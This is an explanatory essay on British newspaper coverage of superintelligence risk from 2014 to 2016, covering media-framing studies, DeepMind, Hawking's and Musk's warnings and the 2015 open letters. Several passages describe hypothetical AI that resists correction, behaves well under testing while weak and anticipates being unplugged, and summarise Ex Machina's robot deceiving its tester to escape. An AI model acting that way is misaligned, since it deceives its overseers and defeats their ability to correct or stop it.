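# How the Guardian and Observer covered superintelligence risk, 2014 to 2016

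## The argument, the two newspapers and the evidence about their coverage

Superintelligence is machine intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Some philosophers and scientists count it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Novelists and film-makers had used the idea for decades before British newspapers began to treat it as news. Two of those newspapers, the Guardian and the Observer, which had the same owner, covered the subject from Google's purchase of the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014 to a speech by the physicist Stephen Hawking in Cambridge in October 2016.

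### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the fullest case in those years for worrying about superintelligence. His book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, but he had worked on the subject for much longer. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, traces his definition of existential risk to a 2002 article.

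The argument begins with machines that match people. The AI of 2014 was narrow, so a program that played chess could not also help to diagnose a disease. General AI would handle most tasks that a person can. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reports a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. They strongly expected machines able to do most human jobs, at least as well as a typical person, to arrive within the century, but thought it very difficult to predict when. Bostrom's argument depends on such machines arriving at some point, but not on the date.

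A machine that can do most human jobs can presumably do the job of an AI researcher. It could then help to design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in a process called the intelligence explosion. The speed of this process matters because people could watch and adjust if machines took decades to go from human level to far beyond it, but if it took weeks, people would have to live with whatever they had built at the start. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of the British press on a University of Nottingham blog, Nerlich (2023) quotes a passage in which Bostrom compares humanity, faced with this prospect, to "small children playing with a bomb".

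Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at achieving goals, and he holds that almost any level of it can go with almost any goal. His best-known illustration, from 2003, is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has no hostility towards people, but they use up materials that could become paperclips, and they might switch the machine off, which would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom adds that many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful: staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources. A machine could therefore come into conflict with people even if nobody had designed it to. Nerlich quotes Hawking making the same point, that the danger lies in competence rather than malice.

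The last part of the argument is that engineers might not be able to fix a faulty superintelligent machine as they would any other product. A machine with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, because a corrected machine would no longer pursue that goal. A superintelligent one would also have the means to resist. It might behave well while it was weak enough to be stopped, so good behaviour during testing would prove little. Bostrom concludes that people must solve the control problem before they build such a machine, because they may not get a second attempt.

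Critics have questioned each of these steps. Better designs may become harder to find once the easy ones are gone, which would slow improvement enough for people to react. Engineers may learn to give machines the goals they intend, or to build machines that accept correction. Bostrom's conclusion depends on every step, but he does not have to be certain of any of them, because even a modest chance of extinction would be serious. Another objection concerns priorities rather than logic. Horváthová describes a large group of researchers and activists in AI ethics who see the whole debate as a distraction from existing harms, such as workplace surveillance and discriminatory algorithms.

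The argument doesn't require a machine to be conscious, to hate anyone or to have a body. A short article can easily add these things, particularly when it runs under a picture from the *Terminator* films. Even careful readers make this mistake. In a one-line summary of *Superintelligence*, Nerlich describes Bostrom as speculating about the emergence of sentience.

### The Guardian and the Observer

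The Guardian comes out from Monday to Saturday and the Observer on Sundays. Each had its own editor in these years, but they shared a website under the Guardian's name, so researchers who search it can mistake an Observer article for a Guardian one. Nerlich, for example, credits the Guardian with Tim Adams's June 2016 interview with Bostrom, which ran in the Observer. A figure for "the Guardian" in a study of online articles may therefore include Observer articles, and none of the studies below gives a separate figure for the Observer.

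The kind of article a warning appears in also matters. A news report covers an event, such as a famous physicist saying that AI could end the human race, without endorsing the claim. A columnist argues for an opinion. A reviewer judges a book or a film, and can describe Bostrom's argument at length while rejecting it. An interview gives a lot of space to one person's views, usually mixed with the interviewer's impressions. A newspaper that ran a dozen news reports of warnings and a dozen columns mocking them would have published a lot about superintelligence without taking a position on it. That is hard to see from a count of articles or of the gloomy words in them.

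### Counting words in four outlets

This account of the coverage relies on studies and on passages quoted by other writers, not on a full reading of both newspapers. The largest set of figures that includes the Guardian comes from a computer analysis of 3,098 articles published from January 2010 to May 2021 in the Guardian, the New York Times and two technology publications, Wired and Gizmodo. An article qualified if it used "AI" or "artificial intelligence" at least twice in the text, or once in the headline or short description.

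The researchers wanted to find frames. Framing means choosing which aspects of a story to stress, which suggests to readers how to judge it. Their software kept only the nouns, verbs and adjectives, and gave each word more weight the more often it occurred in one article and the less often in the rest. It then sorted articles with similar weighted words into 14 groups, and the researchers named each group based on its top ten words. As a check, two people sorted 210 of the articles by hand and agreed with the software in 90% of cases.

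The largest group was "Robots in Culture", with 691 articles, followed by "A.I. & Research" with 564. Smaller groups covered weapons (110 articles) and games (100), but none was specifically for superintelligence or extinction. An article on Bostrom's book could have fallen into "Robots in Culture", where "fiction", "novel" and "book" were leading words, or into "A.I. & Research", and the totals would not show which.

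Coverage nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015 and peaked in 2018, so 2014 to 2016 fall in a period of rapid growth. The software also scored each article's tone. It started from a short list of positive and negative words and rated other words by how close in meaning they were to those.

| Outlet | Articles | Mean sentiment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 1,249 | −0.02 | 1.01 |
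| New York Times | 454 | −0.15 | 0.85 |
| Wired | 694 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Gizmodo | 701 | 0.32 | 1.2 |

The Guardian's average is effectively neutral. Its articles may have been mostly bland, or excited and alarmed ones may have cancelled out. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average, suggests the second explanation is somewhat more likely. But the average covers more than eleven years and every kind of AI story, from voice assistants to cancer scans, so it cannot show the tone of the few articles about machines destroying humanity.

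Most of the other results pool the four outlets. The Guardian supplied about 40% of the articles, so the pooled figures are weighted towards it, but the majority came from American publications. The measure of risk is a bigger problem, because the software searched for only four dangers: biased data, surveillance, cyber-crime and cyber-war, and disinformation. It found at least one of them in more than half of the articles, most often bias. Extinction was not on the list, so an article wholly about Bostrom's argument could have counted as mentioning no risk.

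Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, criticises the method itself, objecting that the 14 "frames" are really topics. This seems right, since a label such as "A.I. & Healthcare" identifies an article's subject but not how the writer wanted readers to see it. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, tested the general problem by analysing later Swiss, German, British and American coverage both by hand and with a different type of software. The software detected topics fairly reliably but was poor at context, including the speaker's position, which is what distinguishes a report of a warning from an attack on it.

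### Positive overall, negative up close

Reviews of earlier research suggest that media coverage of AI has been mostly positive. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, found that most earlier studies judged coverage positive overall, with some exceptions and a slight drift towards the negative over time. They also found wide agreement that coverage increased sharply around 2014 to 2016. Sanguinetti (2025), in *The coverage of AI in the news media*, reviewed 55 articles and found coverage mostly positive and often speculative, with a sharp rise around 2015. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites another review of 30 studies, by Saba Rebecca Brause and coauthors, which had much the same result.

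The evidence for a change over time is weaker. Graves-Sandriman contrasts a study of American news from 2009 to 2018, which found coverage becoming more negative, with a larger study of British and American news from 1980 to 2020, which found the opposite.

These reviews also rely heavily on certain newspapers and subjects. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that the New York Times was the dominant source in several of the most comprehensive studies. Much of the positive coverage comes from business news, which presents AI as a source of growth and savings. If a newspaper printed fifty hopeful articles about start-ups and five frightening ones about extinction, a study of its AI coverage would correctly classify that coverage as positive.

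For *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, a master's project at the University of Alberta, Jones (2015) collected articles from 2014 that contained the full phrase "artificial intelligence" from the websites of the Guardian, the New York Times, the Sydney Morning Herald and the Toronto Star. Jones read the articles in several rounds and kept those that argued at length about good or bad outcomes of AI. These made up 34 of the Guardian's 68 articles and 28 of the New York Times's 130, so the Guardian's articles were more than twice as likely to contain such an argument.

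Jones judged the coverage mainly negative and sorted it into three frames. The competition frame covered war, job losses, and rivalry with China or with large technology companies. The nature frame covered machines as companions and substitutes for people, and the loss of control that might follow. The artifice frame covered the constant references to films, magic and religious faith. Jones reported that none of the references to AI in fiction was positive.

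This is closer to the subject than anything in the software analysis, but it also has weaknesses. Jones worked alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the articles the same way. The verdict combines four newspapers on three continents. Jones also claims that such articles force readers into an anti-technology view, which the evidence can't show because the project did not include any readers. The count of 34 articles is probably the most useful result for the Guardian, because it depends least on Jones's opinion of the tone.

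### Searching for a phrase

In June 2023 Nerlich took a more direct approach and searched Nexis, a database of newspaper articles, for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search returned more than 2,000 articles in English since 2005. That was too many to read for a blog post, so Nerlich narrowed the search to British newspapers, which left about 200 articles, the earliest from 2007. Worldwide, the number of articles rose noticeably only from about 2017, after Hawking's Cambridge speech.

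The search can't establish whether the subject was rare before then, because "existential risk" was an academic's term and the people who made headlines mostly used other words. Elon Musk, the head of the electric-car company Tesla, called AI our "biggest existential threat", and Hawking spoke of the end of the human race. An article that quoted either of them without also using Bostrom's phrase would be missing from the 200, while an article about pandemics that mentions AI in passing would count. Nerlich, who says that the post only scratches the surface, gives no separate totals for the Guardian or the Observer.

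Horváthová searched British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, using a long list of keywords instead of a single phrase. In a trial run, many of the articles containing the keywords touched on the theme only in passing, so someone still had to read them. Horváthová doubts that even the long list found every relevant article, and says earlier research had looked at how AI in general was portrayed but not at existential risk in particular.

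Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, comes closest to filling that gap for these years. Galanos compiled a chronology of public warnings from 2014 to 2018, asked why the people issuing them should be believed, and concluded that they were undeniably expert in their own fields but that their knowledge of AI was questionable. The criticism applies to Hawking and, to a lesser degree, Musk. It applies much less to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, who signed a warning with Hawking in the Independent in May 2014.

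## 2014: DeepMind, Bostrom's book and the warnings of Hawking and Musk

### Google buys DeepMind

At the end of January 2014 Google confirmed that it had bought DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in London in 2010 to build general AI. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* counted the purchase as Google's ninth in robotics in little over a year, although DeepMind said it built learning algorithms, first for simulations, e-commerce and games. The Monitor gave the price as $400 million. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a history of DeepMind, put it at £400 million, or $658 million, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, so the Monitor's figure may have had the wrong currency sign.

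To explain what Google had bought, the Monitor quoted what Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, had told the Guardian. Shanahan said DeepMind was interested in reinforcement learning and deep learning, and pointed out that Google had a lot of data to process. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error and is rewarded when it does well, while deep learning uses large networks of simple units to find patterns in data. The Guardian therefore gave its readers a specialist's account of at least some of the technology and a sensible commercial reason for the deal. One quotation chosen by another newspaper can't show whether the Guardian article also discussed danger.

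The risks of AI did come up in the negotiations. The Monitor ended by citing a report in the Information, a technology news site, that Google was setting up an AI ethics board as part of the deal. According to Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) in *Ego, fear and money*, the founders had insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any general AI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. In a 2014 interview with MIT Technology Review, quoted by 9to5Google, Hassabis talked about the board and said the company was still playing Atari games, "but we are on the first rungs of the ladder".

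The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than 18 months after the sale, in a room next to Elon Musk's office at the rocket company SpaceX. The meeting went badly for DeepMind. Later that year, Musk helped found a rival laboratory, OpenAI. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Hassabis was angry that Musk had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them against the company.

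In October 2017 DeepMind launched a second, public ethics group. *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) presented it as a response to fears that AI could slip out of human control. But the topics listed in Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* were mostly more immediate, such as biased algorithms and accountability. Quartz noted that the original board was still secret. Suleyman said the board dealt with general AI, which was 10 to 30 years away. A separate panel reviewed the company's contested work with National Health Service patient data.

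9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* relays a later magazine report that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement would give the board, not Google, control of any general AI that DeepMind built. This claim rests on one unnamed source, and the same report repeats a rumour that all three founders sat on the board, which would make it much less independent than the one they had asked for. None of these accounts records a decision by the board. Newspapers could report the board's creation in January 2014, but they had very little to follow up because its membership was secret.

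### Kurzweil's forecast and Winfield's objections

In February the Observer ran another Google story, an interview with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who had recently become a director of engineering at the company. It led to headlines such as "2029: the year when robots will have the power to outsmart their makers". That headline seems to have run on the newspapers' own website, since a later essay by the roboticist Alan Winfield gives a Guardian address for it. Kurzweil does not appear after 2007 in the British articles containing "existential risk" that Nerlich collected, but the Observer was still giving his predictions plenty of room in 2014, so a search for a phrase can miss relevant coverage.

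In *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029*, Winfield (2014) called Kurzweil "profoundly wrong". Earlier that month, Winfield had complained about the excitement over DeepMind's sale, which amounted to a large AI company buying a small one. In replying to Kurzweil, Winfield first questioned the word "smarter", arguing that people have several kinds of intelligence, including emotional and social intelligence, so there is no single scale on which a robot could overtake them. Human intelligence also depends on having a body, and on years of growing up and being taught. Engineers didn't know how to reproduce either, or how to build a machine that could learn something in one setting and apply it in a completely different one.

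Winfield also argued that faster computers would not solve these problems, just as a large pile of marble does not make a cathedral without a design and the skill to build it. Of his objections, this one has held up the worst. He was right that computing power is not enough by itself, but it has mattered much more than his comparison suggests. The LessWrong *Book review* says that people in AI have underestimated brute force more often than they have underestimated intelligence, and that DeepMind itself fell behind for a while after making this mistake around 2019.

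These objections concern the date, and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the date. Winfield took on the argument itself a few years later. Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, an essay from 2019, describes the danger as a chain of five "big ifs":

1. People build an AI equivalent to a human.
2. It comes to understand fully how it works.
3. It uses this knowledge to make itself superintelligent.
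4. It starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

Winfield thinks the second and third are especially doubtful. He argues that an AI as clever as an ordinary person could not redesign itself, because it would need all of its design team's knowledge and an idea the team had missed. He also expects each improvement to be harder than the last.

A chain like this makes the outcome less likely than any single step. Winfield gives no probabilities, but if each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, all five would happen about 3% of the time. With an 80% chance for each, they would all happen about 33% of the time. The risk therefore depends on how likely each step is as well as on the number of steps, and even 3% would be alarming if the outcome were extinction. The last step is also less reassuring than it looks, because Bostrom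 expects a superintelligent machine to anticipate an attempt to unplug it.

In the essay, Winfield also estimates the energy needed to produce human-level AI by artificial evolution, in which a computer breeds simulated creatures and keeps the best. The total is E = gpe, where g is the number of generations, p is the population size and e is the energy used to simulate and test one creature. For a creature with a brain as complex as a person's, he puts e at 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). He multiplies this by a million to cover the generations, the populations, the other species that would have to evolve alongside it and the failed attempts, which gives 100,000 exajoules. Humanity used about 539 exajoules in 2010, so the project would take all the world's energy for nearly 200 years.

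The calculation scales up enormously from a simulated robot with a nervous system the size of a tiny worm's, and Winfield admits that the assumptions are shaky. Even if they are right, they rule out only evolution as a route. The essay names two others, designing an AI and reverse-engineering the brain, and Bostrom's argument requires only one of them to work.

Winfield's essay still recommends being "cautious and prepared" and suggests that AI research should need ethical approval, as research on human subjects does. Winfield objects that people who worry about superintelligence have picked one unlikely possibility out of many and, as a result, have less time for climate change, inequality and bioterrorism.

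### A warning in the Independent

The first of the year's famous warnings appeared in a rival newspaper, the Independent, on 1 May. Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote the article, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. They argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, though tempting, would be "potentially our worst mistake in history".

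This claim is milder than those made later in the year. The four writers asked people to take a possibility seriously, and a reader could agree with them while thinking it remote. Their argument that the subject was more than science fiction was weakened somewhat by their use of a science fiction film to make it.

### The reception of *Superintelligence*

The Guardian reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July, soon after its publication. The reviewer, Caspar Henderson, covered it together with a book by James Lovelock, the scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis that life on Earth regulates its own environment.

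Other sites often mentioned the films first. In March, The Next Web (2014) introduced the work of Bostrom's institute with a "Terminator-style scenario". A MetaFilter post from September, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), opened with *Terminator* and *The Matrix*, then listed coverage of Bostrom's book in three American publications. One of them, Slate, had printed an excerpt under the headline "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines".

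Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, an admiring review of Bostrom's book in the journal Futures, complained that "mischaracterizations of his ideas and those of his endorsers abound in the media". The complaint is mainly about opinion articles that tried to debunk Musk and others by listing things AI could not yet do. Brundage cites one from the technology site Gigaom and another from Business Insider, which gave seven reasons why Musk was wrong to fear killer robots. Brundage argues that these articles overlook Bostrom's argument, which accepts that highly intelligent machines may be decades away but holds that making them safe is hard enough to justify starting the research now.

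Two articles are not much support for "abound", and neither comes from the Guardian or the Observer. But other cases are easy to find, even among careful reviewers. In *Machine Smart*, a long and thoughtful review in Issues in Science and Technology, Dan Gordon calls the book "a serious argument" but makes two mistakes that make it sound more like science fiction than it is. Gordon writes that Bostrom expects an AI to improve itself within seconds, hours or days, and that Bostrom thinks copies of human brains will probably arrive before other kinds of AI. According to Brundage, Bostrom thinks that a slow take-off "cannot be excluded" and that ordinary AI is the most plausible route.

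Gordon's main criticism is that it is hard to see how anyone could plan to control a machine's motives if nobody knows where its intelligence will come from. Nobody knew how to get from the software of 2014 to general intelligence. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but at a demonstration the year before the review, every application still needed endless retraining. Gordon allowed that scale alone might be enough, but saw no sign of it yet.

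Brundage also collects three objections from people who had thought about the intelligence explosion in detail. They are easiest to follow with Bostrom's formula, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. At first the effort comes from human engineers. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, most of it comes from the machine, so a cleverer machine puts in more effort and becomes cleverer still. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if the difficulty stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if the difficulty doubles too.

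The researcher Katja Grace questioned the top of the fraction because she had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, questioned the bottom, saying that difficulty might grow so steeply that machines reach a limit. He suggested that people may already be near the same limit, which could explain why whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours without being superintelligent. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could get far ahead of everyone else because, in his view, intelligence is a collection of separate skills with "no one place to improve it".

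Hanson and Grace made these points on blogs, and Bengio's appeared in Popular Science in January 2015. Their objections are much better than a list of things computers can't do, because they would still matter if computers improved.

In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine friendly, but thinks it is rational to expect a solution, as people do with many unsolved problems. He argues that fear of a very improbable disaster should not delay the benefits of AI. His argument assumes that people will have time to find the solution, which Bostrom doubts.

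### Musk in October and Hawking in December

In 2014 Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October, Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was our "biggest existential threat" and that developing it was like "summoning the demon". None of these remarks explains how the harm would happen. The demon metaphor also fits Bostrom's argument poorly, because the paperclip machine in that argument isn't malicious.

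In December, Hawking told the BBC that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human ...". He argued that an AI would redesign itself faster and faster, and that people, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete. This is the idea of an intelligence explosion, and it is a much bolder claim than the one Hawking had signed in May. But he did not explain what goals such an AI might have, so a reader would not learn why a cleverer machine would harm people.

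Hawking's first sentence spread much further than his explanation. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher sceptical of these fears, quotes it in *Should we be afraid of AI?* shortly after a passage about machines that "behave like Terminator" and enslave humanity. In his answer to the BBC, Hawking talked about competition and mentioned no such machines. Nerlich found that the Sunday Times used the sentence again in August 2015, in a story about autonomous weapons, and that the Financial Times repeated Musk's tweet that December. Newspapers could therefore reuse a few remarks for more than a year, and someone counting the articles might overestimate how many people were issuing warnings.

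All of these warnings were first made outside the Guardian and the Observer. Hawking and the other three wrote for the Independent, Musk was speaking at a university, and the BBC conducted the December interview. The Guardian could still choose how much space and explanation to give the warnings.

### Famous outsiders and AI specialists

Galanos calls people like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts" because they carry the authority they earned in one field into another. In Galanos's account, their statements to the press shaped the picture of AI as an existential threat and then entered government documents in Britain, the United States and the European Union, while AI experts were largely absent. Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which is based partly on interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, repeats this criticism and extends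 it to utopian promises about AI. Kurzweil fits the utopian part of the criticism less easily, because he is an inventor with a senior engineering job at Google.

Russell is the obvious counterexample, a specialist who signed the first big warning of the year, so specialists were not entirely absent. But the other three authors were physicists, and Russell's presence did little to change whom people associated with the warning. Nine years later, Nerlich lists the article's four authors but still describes it as "warnings from Hawking and others", and most newspaper readers probably remembered it that way too. This supports a narrower version of Galanos's claim, that specialists took part but fame decided who got the attention.

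The claim is weaker at explaining where the worry came from. Metz and colleagues describe a lunch at SpaceX, about two years after DeepMind's founding, at which Musk explained his plan to settle Mars in case of disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of this, and he soon invested in DeepMind. So one of the loudest outsiders got at least part of his fear from someone who was building the technology. Outsiders also influenced DeepMind's founders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and internet philosopher, had introduced Hassabis to their first major investor.

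Galanos recommends bringing more AI experts into policymaking. Consulting more of them would probably have improved the newspapers' coverage too, since Bengio's objection explains much more than Musk's talk of a demon. But experts are not neutral. Many of those Galanos interviewed admitted to exaggerating slightly to win funding, even though they also thought hype could harm their research. They also disagreed about what AI is, and a reporter who phoned Russell and Winfield in 2014 would have heard them disagree about how much there was to worry about.

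## 2015: two open letters, Ex Machina and the founding of OpenAI

### A letter about research and a letter about weapons

In 2015 thousands of people signed two open letters about AI, which journalists and academics have often confused since. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, hosted both. Its president was Max Tegmark, one of the physicists who had written for the Independent the year before. Hawking, Musk and Stuart Russell signed both letters, but the letters called for very different things.

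The research priorities letter came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January, as Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported at the time. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) announced the letter on 11 January in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), when just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it. The institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the letter itself, recommends more research on making AI reliable and useful to society. It says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and that AI might help to end disease and poverty. It doesn't mention superintelligence, extinction or weapons, and its only hint of danger is a reference to "potential pitfalls".

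The letter's mild wording allowed people with very different views to sign it. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky signed, as did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who later became one of the best-known critics of fears about extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and all three founders of DeepMind also signed. Galanos's complaint that AI experts were largely absent from the public warnings doesn't apply to this letter, although signing it meant only that someone thought the research was worth doing.

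On 15 January Musk promised the institute $10 million for research of this kind. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". By his own account, the famous outsider was following the specialists on this occasion. Most of the money was for technical work on AI, and the rest was for fields such as law, economics and ethics (CSER, 2015).

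The institute used the donation to fund 37 projects, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. It also gave a £1 million grant to CSER and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which the University of Oxford announced on 1 July in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, paid for the grant. Bostrom and CSER's founders had signed a letter asking for more research, and their own institutes now had money to do it. That is a normal way for a new field to grow, but a reporter could reasonably have mentioned the connection.

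Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, announced the autonomous weapons letter on 28 July at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. A day later, Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed. Stop Killer Robots (2015) later counted 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines these weapons as ones that select and attack targets without human intervention. An armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description would count, but a drone whose human pilot picks the targets would not. The signatories thought such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". They accepted that replacing soldiers with machines could save soldiers' lives, but argued that it would also make going to war easier. Their main argument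 was that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, so any major power could mass-produce them cheaply, and they would then reach the black market, terrorists and dictators. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They also had a professional motive, since they feared a public backlash against AI as a whole.

The danger from autonomous weapons requires only narrow AI and people who want to kill, whereas Bostrom's argument concerns a superintelligent machine that does harm nobody wanted. A weapons ban would do little about Bostrom's problem, and research that makes AI do what its owner wants could give a dictator more reliable weapons.

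### How the letters ran together

GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), published the day the weapons letter came out, said the letter's concerns had been "aired in a similar letter in January". The January letter does not mention weapons, and GBH even quoted its hopeful line about disease and poverty. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* introduced the January letter as a response to fears of AI "developing beyond human control", which summarises Bostrom's worry well but not the letter itself.

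Nerlich's account of 2015 begins with Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists calling for a weapons ban. The source is a Sunday Times article from 2 August, so the account puts July's weapons letter at the start of the year, in place of January's research letter. The two are easy to confuse because CIO also gave the January total as more than 1,000, so "Hawking, Musk and 1,000 scientists" could describe either letter. The institute's own website now misdates both letters, giving 28 October 2015 for the January one and 9 February 2016 for the July one.

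Musk's donation did have a small connection to the weapons letter. A little over 1% of the money, $136,000, paid for a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", the phrase that later appeared in the letter. Horváthová makes a different mistake, describing the donation as a gift to "Bostrom's Future of Life Institute". Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute.

The Guardian itself published an example in August 2017, when Musk and 115 other specialists again called for a ban on autonomous weapons. In the passage Nerlich quotes, the Guardian recalled that Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, then added that people thought AI's destructive potential was distant. That fairly described opinion on superintelligence. But the article was about autonomous weapons, which the 2015 signatories had expected within years, and a reader could easily have concluded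 that these were distant too.

### Shadbolt and the "lone voice"

On 22 January 2015, eleven days after CSER announced the research letter, the Guardian published an argument by Nigel Shadbolt, an AI expert at Oxford. As Nerlich quotes it, Shadbolt wrote that "dumb-smart" programs, used at scale, can become "an existential risk". He argued that a system needn't be reflective at all to cause havoc, and gave the examples of Ebola and HIV, which copy themselves without understanding anything.

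Shadbolt's comparison with Ebola and HIV is a good argument that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious or hating people. Bostrom's machine is dangerous because it is so competent, whereas Shadbolt's programs would be dangerous because so many of them were running and none understood what it was doing. The comparison supports a warning about disasters better than one about "existential" risk, because Ebola and HIV have killed enormous numbers of people without threatening the survival of the species, and most simple programs do not copy themselves or evolve.

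Nerlich, a former colleague of Shadbolt's, says that Shadbolt's "seems to have been a lone voice" in an increasingly alarmist debate. But Nerlich's search found Shadbolt only because he used the phrase "existential risk". A columnist who thought killer robots were nonsense had no need to use that phrase, so the search would tend to miss calmer writers.

The Guardian headlines from 2014 that Jones collected make it hard to believe that Shadbolt was the only person in either newspaper who was not simply sounding the alarm. One from 6 January, "Forget artificial intelligence. It's artificial idiocy we need to worry about", sounds close to Shadbolt's point. Others were "Don't believe the science hype – we haven't created true AI yet" and "Artificial Intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein monster". The *Frankenstein* article is dated 10 August, a Sunday, so it probably came from the Observer.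 In December the Guardian reported that Google's Eric Schmidt considered worries about AI normal but "misguided". All of these are from the year before, and a headline is weak evidence of an article's content.

### A machine that deceives its tester

*Ex Machina*, a film written and directed by Alex Garland, reached British cinemas that January. Caleb, a young programmer at a search-engine company, wins a week at the remote home of its founder, Nathan, who asks him to test a robot called Ava. In the standard Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Caleb can see that Ava is a machine, so he has to decide whether she seems to have a mind anyway. Nathan is really testing whether Ava can manipulate Caleb into helping her escape. She persuades Caleb that they have a bond and that Nathan will destroy her. Caleb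 helps her escape, and she leaves him locked in the house.

The Guardian had recently written a lot about the Turing test. In June 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed it. Nine of the 68 Guardian headlines in Jones's list are about the test or the program. Jones quotes a prediction from one of these articles that winners of such tests would remain "the least scary output of artificial intelligence research", because a program can pass by imitating human weaknesses. In *Ex Machina* the machine is dangerous because it can pass for something with human feelings.

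*Ex Machina* is closer to Bostrom's argument than *The Terminator* is. In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war and sends armed robots after the survivors, who can see the threat and fight it with guns. Ava needs only to convince one person who can open the doors. Caleb cannot tell from her good behaviour during the test what she will do afterwards. Bostrom distrusts tests of a machine that is still weak enough to stop for the same reason. Writers who wanted to explain this problem now had a popular example.

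Ex Machina was still an imperfect illustration of Bostrom's argument. Ava has a human face and body, the characters spend much of the film discussing whether she is conscious, and she wants freedom, as a human prisoner would. Bostrom's paperclip machine could be dangerous without any of these traits. The film also ends with a stabbing, so it does not abandon violent robots entirely.

*Ex Machina* doesn't seem to have replaced the older films. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of expert interviews from 2022, *The Terminator* was the most common example, followed by HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Ex Machina* appeared only among a group of other films. *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, a 2025 paper, puts *The Terminator*, *Transcendence* and *Ex Machina* in one category of films about dangerous, manipulative AI that wants to surpass humans. "Manipulative"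 describes Ava much better than Skynet, so the category hides the most useful difference between the films.

### The Terminator in headlines and pictures

The Terminator framing was familiar before 2014. According to Nerlich, some tabloids called CSER the centre for Terminator studies when its founders announced their plans in 2012. AI was only one of the centre's four main subjects, along with climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology.

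Musk, like journalists, referred to the Terminator films. In June 2014 he discussed his investment in DeepMind on the American television channel CNBC, and the Guardian ran the headline "Elon Musk says he invested in DeepMind over 'Terminator' fears". The quotation marks attribute the comparison to Musk, so the newspaper can hardly be blamed for inventing it, though an editor may have been glad to have the word.

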